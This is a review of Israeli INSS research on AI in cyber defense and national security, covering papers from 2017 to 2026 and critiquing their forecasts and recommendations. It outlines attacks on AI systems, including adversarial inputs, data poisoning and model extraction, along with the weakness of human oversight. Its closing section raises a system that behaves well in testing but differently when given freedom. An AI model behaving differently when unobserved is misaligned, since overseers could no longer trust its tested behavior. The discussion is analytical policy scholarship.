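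They also reported that a simple neural network had detected 90 percent of malware in a simulation, and that a platform using a larger type, a deep neural network, had predicted attacks 85 percent of the time. They thought this might open a new phase in which defenders predict attacks. The 85 percent figure is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a company's network handles a million connections, of which 100 are hostile. A system that catches 85 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

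The authors turned to expert systems for responding to intrusions. These systems combine a store of specialist knowledge with a procedure for reasoning from it. A case-based system looks up similar past problems and adapts their solutions, so it can improve with experience. A rule-based system checks whether a condition holds and then selects an action, but it can't write new rules. Either kind can monitor many machines in real time and send a warning with the necessary information to security staff, who decide what to do.

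Wirkuttis and Klein listed four drawbacks:

- AI systems could not yet protect a network without people.
- They needed large amounts of data, which threatened privacy, and organizations might not learn how a system used their data or reached its conclusions.
- Existing law did not necessarily cover them, and people might lose control over the consequences of their autonomy.
- They had no moral code, so they might make decisions that a person would not.

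The first and third drawbacks are hard to fix together, because giving machines enough autonomy to need people less also makes the loss of control worse. The authors argued that neither people nor AI had succeeded alone, and that defenders needed both for the time being. Machines would handle the volume of data, and people would deal with new threats and choose the countermeasures. The authors also recommended "socially responsible use" of AI, but didn't say what that would require of a company or a government.

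Their argument assumes that the people in charge can tell when the machine is wrong. They called neural networks black boxes and listed hidden reasoning as a privacy problem, but they didn't ask whether it would keep staff from supervising the system. They also didn't discuss the effects of attacks on the AI system itself.

### A target

Antebi and Gil Baram addressed that question in the journal's March 2020 issue. They reviewed existing research and reported no experiment of their own. Much of the technical part comes from published surveys, and some examples come from the press.

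An AI system runs on ordinary computers, so an attacker can break into it in the usual ways. Antebi and Baram gave three reasons why it also has its own weaknesses. Its owners often want it to run without people, for speed and accuracy, so nobody may be watching when it goes wrong. It learns from large amounts of data, which an attacker may be able to corrupt. Even its makers often can't explain how it reached a result, so an operator may not be able to tell an attack from normal operation.

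An adversarial input exploits how a system classifies what it receives. An image classifier, for example, learns statistical patterns in pixels, which may not be the features a person would use. An attacker can therefore make the system misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. The attack doesn't alter the system's code, so a search for malware would not detect it.

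In data poisoning, an attacker with access to the training data inserts false examples, from which the system learns a false rule. Antebi and Baram mentioned models that set insurance premiums or grant loans, where poisoned data could benefit the attacker or harm a particular group. Other attackers try to copy a model by studying its answers, or to recover private information from it, such as the identities of people in a face recognition system.

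Defenders can filter the training data, train the system on examples of likely attacks or add random noise to protect private information. The authors named these methods but said little about how well they work. They also listed evasion, in which an attacker disguises something to get it past a filter, separately from adversarial inputs, though evasion is usually a form of adversarial input.

Antebi and Baram warned that human oversight of AI systems was likely to be "merely for show", because people can't see how the systems reach their results and can't keep up with the speed and volume of their work. Experts and military officers held that people should be responsible for what AI systems do. Antebi and Baram thought this needed more discussion, since nobody can find all the weaknesses in such systems.

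This is a serious objection to the division of labor that Wirkuttis and Klein proposed three years earlier. An operator who approves every recommendation for lack of time or means to check it adds little protection, but may still be blamed. The warning applies equally to weapons. Antebi and Baram noted that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot can operate completely autonomously, and that the governments using them have chosen to keep people involved. Whether those people exercise real control depends on how much they can understand in the seconds available.

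The paper is not always consistent about this. It assumes that an autonomous system would report any attack it identified. Such reporting would help little against an attack that works by deceiving the system, and the next page warns that a successful manipulation might go unnoticed for a long time.

They ended with five recommendations, written for Israel but meant to be useful elsewhere:

1. Set standards for military and critical civilian AI systems, including built-in oversight or ways to verify that nobody has manipulated them. The government should pay for protection where companies have no commercial reason to do so.
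2. Fund continuing research by the defense establishment into the weaknesses of autonomous systems and into specific remedies.
3. Define procedures for supervising cyber operations that use AI, and enforce them.
4. Test AI defenses in joint exercises with allies.
5. Work with like-minded countries to influence international practice and draw up a charter.

The exercises are the most practical of these because they could expose faults before an enemy does. The standards would be the most valuable but the hardest to write. The paper cited an American officer, Colonel Stoney Trent of the Pentagon's AI center, who had complained that there were few tools for testing whether an AI system could resist hacking. A rule requiring such tests would have little effect until somebody built the tools. Antebi and Baram recognized the gap in explainability and wanted legal and regulatory controls to fill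 it in the meantime, but they didn't say which uses a regulator should forbid.

### An instrument of political influence

Matthew Crosston, a research fellow in the cyber program, wrote about AI as a product that governments sell to one another. In the same issue of INSS's journal, he argued that China was exporting surveillance and censorship tools, and its way of governing along with them. He called the possible result "cyber colonization".

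Crosston started with Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan to turn China from a maker of cheap goods into a producer of advanced technology. American critics complained mainly about subsidies, forced technology transfer and access to the Chinese market. Crosston thought they were missing the larger danger. If China no longer needed American technology, it could supply other countries on its own terms, without setting conditions on democracy or civil liberties. He expected many governments in Africa, Latin America and South Asia to welcome the technology, especially since China also lent them the money to buy it.

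He reported the skeptics' points that most Chinese patents applied only inside China, that the workforce would shrink, and that China had called in Tesla's engineers to help its own electric car industry. He answered that they were judging a long-term plan by China's present condition. He also argued that China had advanced more by legal means, such as investment, licensing and hiring, than by theft.

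Crosston had good evidence for the exports themselves, a 2019 *New York Times* investigation that reported sales of Chinese surveillance technology to countries including Ecuador, Zimbabwe, Pakistan, Uzbekistan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. But the sales don't show that the systems made the buyers more authoritarian, because governments already inclined to watch their critics would be the most likely to buy them. To test whether the systems had this effect, Crosston would have needed to compare repression before and after the purchases, or to compare the buyers with similar countries that had bought nothing.

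Crosston's evidence about China's motives is weaker. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had said that it supplies technology for "safe city" programs and does not set policy on its use. Crosston replaced the company's name with China's and read the statement as a "de facto admission" that buyers could use the technology as they liked while China kept deniability. Many arms and software companies say the same about their products. He did not compare China's surveillance exports with those of the United States, Europe or Israel, so he couldn't show what was unique to China's.

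His sources and figures also have problems. He quoted at length from an article in *Modern Diplomacy* as an example of impressive but neglected scholarship, though his author's note lists him as executive vice chair of that publication's website. He wrote that the Chinese plan aimed for 70 percent of the global market in innovative technology by 2025, but the target was for the Chinese-made share of core components and materials. He also often moved from AI to satellite navigation and 5G networks, which makes it hard to tell how much of the influence he feared came from AI.

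### The forecasts against events

Two of the predictions in the March 2020 issue can now be checked. Antebi and Baram cited Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, who said in 2017 that China would equal the United States in AI by 2020 and pass it by 2025. They added that "current assessments" supported him, because Chinese researchers were expected to publish as many AI papers as Americans. Crosston's long quotation from *Modern Diplomacy* contained the same date.

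China did not pass the United States. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, the highest score yet on its combined index of benchmarks. Later that month, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, roughly tied it. China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them, but the best open-weight models are still some months behind the American leaders. Antebi and Baram mistakenly treated the number of papers as a measure of who would build the strongest systems.

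They did better on cyberattacks, reporting that researchers expected AI to let people carry out attacks that were previously impossible. Their main example was DeepLocker, IBM's demonstration of malware that stays hidden until it recognizes its target's face or voice. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. This goes well beyond DeepLocker, which used AI only to recognize the target.

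## AI policy research at INSS after the journal

Around the time of the cyber journal's last known issue, INSS researchers began to treat artificial intelligence as a policy question for the whole state. Antebi led this work in a separate program, Advanced Technologies and National Security. She and her colleagues wrote less about networks and more about budgets, staff, computing capacity and the organization of government. By 2026, the research menu on the INSS web page for the 2021 study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* had a heading for advanced technologies but none for cyber.

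### Two articles in *Strategic Assessment*

*Artificial Intelligence and Policy* (Antebi and Dolinko, 2020), published in the January 2020 issue of INSS's general journal, reviewed what research institutes had written about AI. Antebi wrote it with Inbar Dolinko, a master's student and Antebi's research assistant. They found that some researchers mainly wanted governments to prevent or prepare for the dangers of AI, while others mainly wanted them to invest and gain a lead. The American think tank RAND was among the pessimists, with studies of biased algorithms and of automation that could speed up a nuclear response. Antebi and Dolinko criticized the United Nations for dealing almost exclusively with autonomous weapons, arguing that AI more broadly also needed international rules.

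They thought Israel had too little AI policy research for a country with 950 to 1,150 AI start-ups. The existing efforts they cited were a short paper by the Knesset's research center, a study by the Samuel Neaman Institute, and a committee that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had appointed to draft a national program.

Their comparison of an estimated $150 billion AI budget for China with several billion for the United States is misleading. Antebi later explained that the Chinese figure was an estimate of future investment, and that nobody knew how much would come from the government. The figure therefore can't be compared with an American government budget.

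In October 2020, Even and Siman-Tov published *Research in the Intelligence Community in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, about what AI could do for the analysts who write intelligence assessments. They used a scheme from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that divides AI into three waves. The first is rule-based programs, such as tax software, and the second is systems that learn from examples, such as neural networks. Third-wave programs, then in early research, were supposed to need few examples and explain their results.

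Even and Siman-Tov would give machines the tasks that require speed, constant attention and the handling of large volumes of material. Machines would sort and translate incoming material, check it for signs of forgery, combine reports from different sources and look for anomalies day and night. They would also point out missing information, run scenarios and help check analysts' tendency to cling to a first impression or favor evidence that supports their own view. People would keep the work that depends on meaning, such as judging a leader's intentions from speeches and conversations, explaining why something is happening, and making the final decision.

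One example of how an analyst and a machine would work together is assessing the risk of an uprising. The analyst asks whether people in a country have reason to revolt, while the machine checks only whether the data depart from the norm or resemble data from earlier uprisings.

This division is hardest to apply to warnings of war. Even and Siman-Tov hoped that machines would detect unusual enemy activity and compare it with previous cases. But they also wrote that every war is unique, so there is no representative sample for predicting the next one. These views are compatible if the machine only flags unusual activity. The analyst still has the hardest part of the job, which is to tell an exercise from preparations for an attack.

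They also worried that a leader might treat an optimistic simulation as a reliable forecast and start a war because of it. A faulty system can repeat a mistake rapidly and on several machines at once.

Even and Siman-Tov's main technical objection was that machines understood language badly and missed hints, jokes and double meanings. That objection is now out of date. *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (Lorber, 2026) cites American media reports that the military used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to analyze intelligence in the war with Iran. Even and Siman-Tov also predicted that AI would not replace analysts for at least a decade. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) similarly predicted that machines would not replace people in intelligence decisions for the foreseeable future.

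### Memorandum 207

INSS convened a team of experts on AI policy in 2019 and published Antebi's study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, as Memorandum 207 in February 2021. The study introduces AI to commanders and officials and makes proposals for Israel. Antebi (2021) defined AI as data-based computer systems that can produce knowledge and new insights through abilities people had considered uniquely human, such as understanding, reasoning and perception.

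She didn't keep to this definition. She also quoted DARPA's much broader one, "programmed ability to process information," and followed DARPA in counting tax software as first-wave AI. By that definition, almost any computer program is AI. Such a loose definition does little harm in an introduction, but a government with a dedicated AI budget has to know what it may spend the money on.

Antebi sorted the difficulties into four groups.

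| Challenges | Main examples | Related recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Too few servers; missing or secret data; civilian products that don't fit military needs; results nobody can explain | National computing infrastructure; a data strategy; better Hebrew language processing |
| Organizational | Lack of dedicated budgets; competition with companies for staff; senior officials unfamiliar with AI | A national strategy, a body to manage it and a multi-year program; training for non-technical staff |
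| Usage | Failures in new surroundings; biased data; systems too fast for their operators | Safety standards; a decision on which systems must keep human supervision |
| Security and political | The arms race; enemies' use of AI; cyberattacks; unclear legal responsibility; job losses | Ways to counter enemy AI; cooperation with other countries; a policy on international limits |

The study is most specific about data. The security agencies had erased much of what their sensors recorded because storage was expensive. Secrecy kept them from sharing data and algorithms, sometimes within a single organization. The agencies had also collected most of their data in quiet periods, so a system trained on it might fail in a war.

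This problem weakens Antebi's advice on systems that can't explain their results. She argued that it is better to rely on a machine if it is statistically less likely to err than a person, unless the state decides otherwise for reasons such as morality or law. But an error rate measured on peacetime data is weak evidence of how often the machine will be wrong in combat. She described both points within a few pages but did not connect them.

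Her first recommendation was that Israel write a national strategy for AI and create a body to manage it. She took cyber policy as the model because Israel already had a central body that coordinated work and handed out resources in that field. She also wrote that security agencies preferred to work on subjects such as cyber, partly because they could not match the AI budgets of the largest companies.

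She called infrastructure and human resources the "burning issues". Unlike private companies, the security agencies could not use commercial cloud services for their classified work, so she wanted the government to provide hardware, cloud computing and network connections, and to fund them every year. She gave no cost estimate, although the memorandum was meant to help officials set priorities.

On safety, she proposed organizations to write standards and supervise their use, and a code of ethics for the security establishment. Until AI had proved safe and reliable, she argued, research should favor systems that help people over systems that replace them. These aims are sensible, but she didn't say how reliable a system would have to be, how anyone would test it, or whether the supervisors could stop the army from using it. She also wanted Israel to consider at once how to add AI to technologies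 in which it already led, such as drones. She set no deadline for the standards, so Israel could easily add AI to its drones before the standards existed.

### Autonomous weapons and slow law

Antebi used autonomous weapon systems as a test of whether international law could keep up with AI. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, but by 2020 the group had not agreed on a definition. Any limit would need the support of the United States and Russia, which preferred to regulate the technology only after developing it. Systems that learn also change over time, which makes them harder to define in a treaty. She concluded that the states would most likely not reach a consensus.

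Her evidence points more to political deadlock than to technology moving too fast for law. States can ban a weapon early when they want to. In 1995, before armies had made regular use of blinding lasers, states banned them under the same UN convention that covers the talks on autonomous weapons.

Israel is also partly responsible for the deadlock. Antebi wrote that countries with an advantage in the field, including the United States and Israel, had no interest in restricting themselves, for security and economic reasons. Israel makes and exports the Harpy and Harop, loitering munitions that circle an area before striking and that many abroad regard as autonomous weapons.

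She advised Israel to decide for itself which systems must keep human supervision, and to follow international rules and standards closely. She also advised it to work out which uses of AI it wanted to limit by agreement and which limits it should try to prevent. She supported international efforts to keep AI from "rogue elements".

This would protect Israel's freedom of action but would do little to address Antebi's fear that governments would act recklessly if nobody could be held legally responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. An Israeli code of ethics might restrain Israel's army, but it would not bind Iran or an armed group. Antebi recognized that enemies might use AI without the limits Israel set for itself. That is a reason to seek a treaty as well as a domestic code, even if the treaty takes years.

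### Agreement and influence

Israel has since acted on part of this program. The State Comptroller audited the government's work on AI in 2024, the Nagel Committee later delivered its report, and the government made a decision on AI in September 2025. Israel now has a national AI office, which meets Antebi's call for a managing body at least in form, but an office alone does not provide a sound strategy, a lasting budget or enforceable safety standards.

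It is much harder to show that the memorandum caused this, because others had been working on the same questions before INSS published it. The committee Netanyahu had appointed, led by Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, delivered its National Initiative report in September 2020, the month before Antebi dated her preface. She mentioned in passing that officials were already discussing an AI authority.

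The government had also dealt with ethics before. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020) described Israeli policy on AI, ethics and human rights, drawing largely on the National Initiative's report.

According to Tel Aviv University's *Israel's Cyber Security Strategy*, Ben-Israel had also led a cyber taskforce in 2010 and 2011, and the government adopted its recommendations and set up the National Cyber Bureau. He thus had an official commission and a successful precedent, while INSS had neither. Even so, the government did not make its decision on AI until 2025, five years after the National Initiative's report, whereas it had acted on the cyber report within the year. A shortage of expert advice can hardly explain the difference.

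The memorandum could have had some influence through the people who worked on it. Antebi's expert committee included officials from the prime minister's office and the Ministry of Intelligence, the chief data officer of the army's telecommunications branch, and the head of AI at the defense establishment's weapons development administration. It also included Gil Baram, research director of the university workshop that Ben-Israel headed. These members could have taken ideas from INSS back to their offices, or just as well the other way around.

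Tracing Antebi's less common proposals would be a better test of INSS's influence. She proposed a standard head of data science post in each relevant agency and a permanent forum for agencies to share knowledge. A government document that adopted these proposals in her terms or cited her study would give INSS a good claim to influence, but no such document is known. The evidence points to agreement among a small group of experts and officials, many of whom knew one another.

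### The program in 2026

Hadas Lorber appears to lead INSS's technology research now. She wrote two of the three papers that INSS published on the subject in February and March 2026. The Jerusalem Post printed a closely matching article on the Pentagon and described its writer as head of INSS's Deep-Tech and National Security Project. The same writer heads an institute for responsible AI at HIT, a college in Holon. INSS's website still uses the name Advanced Technologies and National Security, so it is unclear whether the project has replaced the older program or belongs to it.

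The February papers return to the shortage of computing power that Antebi had described. "Subsea Data Centers" covers the opportunities and risks for Israel of placing data centers in the sea, partly for AI. Antebi had noted that AI needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and that Facebook had built a data center in northern Sweden to use the cold climate.

In *Digital Sovereignty*, Lorber (2026) defined the concept as a state's ability to control its digital infrastructure, data, core technologies and rules while depending as little as possible on outsiders. She considered Israel's position paradoxical because the country is a leading developer of technology yet increasingly relies on foreign cloud companies and chip suppliers.

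The danger became real within months, when the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). According to a July 1 summary on INSS's *National Cyber Security in Israel*, a few American critical infrastructure organizations received an exemption to use one of them, Mythos 5. Anthropic's models became available again on July 1, but the episode showed that a foreign government could cut off a service with little warning.

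In March, Lorber examined the Pentagon's "AI-first" doctrine, which makes AI a basic part of command, intelligence and operational planning. The American strategy called for AI systems to manage battles, coordinate swarms of unmanned machines and run simulations. The Pentagon had also opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI tools to millions of soldiers and officials.

Her example was the war with Iran. According to the reports she cited, US Central Command also used Claude to identify targets and test courses of action. She concluded that this kind of integration changes how wars are fought, and that Israel should move from separate AI projects to a system-wide approach like the American one.

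The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It shows that American forces used AI, which reportedly shortened the time needed for analysis, but it includes no figure for the time saved, no error rate for the system, and no comparison with what human analysts would have produced. As Even and Siman-Tov had warned in 2020, an army that chooses targets faster may also make mistakes faster.

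Lorber also described Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to remove all its safeguards, arguing that AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of civilians was wrong. The Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk. It later did so, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Even and Siman-Tov had already noted that civilian developers might object to military uses of their software.

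Her advice in March is hard to reconcile with her February paper. She wanted Israel to cooperate more closely with the United States, possibly by connecting the two countries' operational AI systems. That could give Israel access to models it can't build itself, but it would also increase the dependence she had just warned about. A workable policy would have to specify which systems Israel must be able to run alone if an American company or the US government withdraws its support, which the March paper doesn't do.

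### Safety questions the work covers and leaves out

INSS's researchers have written about many of the ways AI can cause harm, including unreliable results, biased data, hacking, false information and unclear responsibility for mistakes. Antebi also discussed "hyperwar", in which machines react to one another so quickly that people can no longer understand or control the fighting. She warned that a race to build the most capable systems could lead countries to neglect safety.

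They have said very little about whether an advanced system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Antebi came closest in a chapter on general AI, meaning a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. She mentioned the problem of controlling such a system, but attributed the fear to "some" people and compared it to science fiction films. Elsewhere she wrote that systems that develop their own code could get out of control and damage vital infrastructure. In discussing explainability, she asked whether a machine and a person share the same understanding of a goal and its limits. Her question is close to the central one in AI alignment, the field that tries to make systems pursue the aims people intend, but she did not return to it in her recommendations.

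The date is part of the explanation. Antebi wrote that general AI did not exist and that experts disagreed about whether it would arrive within two decades, so she could reasonably set it aside in a study meant to guide near-term policy. The date is a weaker excuse for Lorber's 2026 paper on the Pentagon, which was about models already being used in a war. She called for standards of responsible use but treated the risk mainly as a matter of law, oversight and reliability.

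The gap affects the safeguards that INSS recommends. Reliability tests measure how often a system fails at a task, so they may not reveal a system that performs well during testing but behaves differently once people give it more freedom. Human supervision has a similar limit if the supervisor relies on the system for information about what it is doing. Israel would need tests for unintended aims and a rule for what to do when a useful system fails them.
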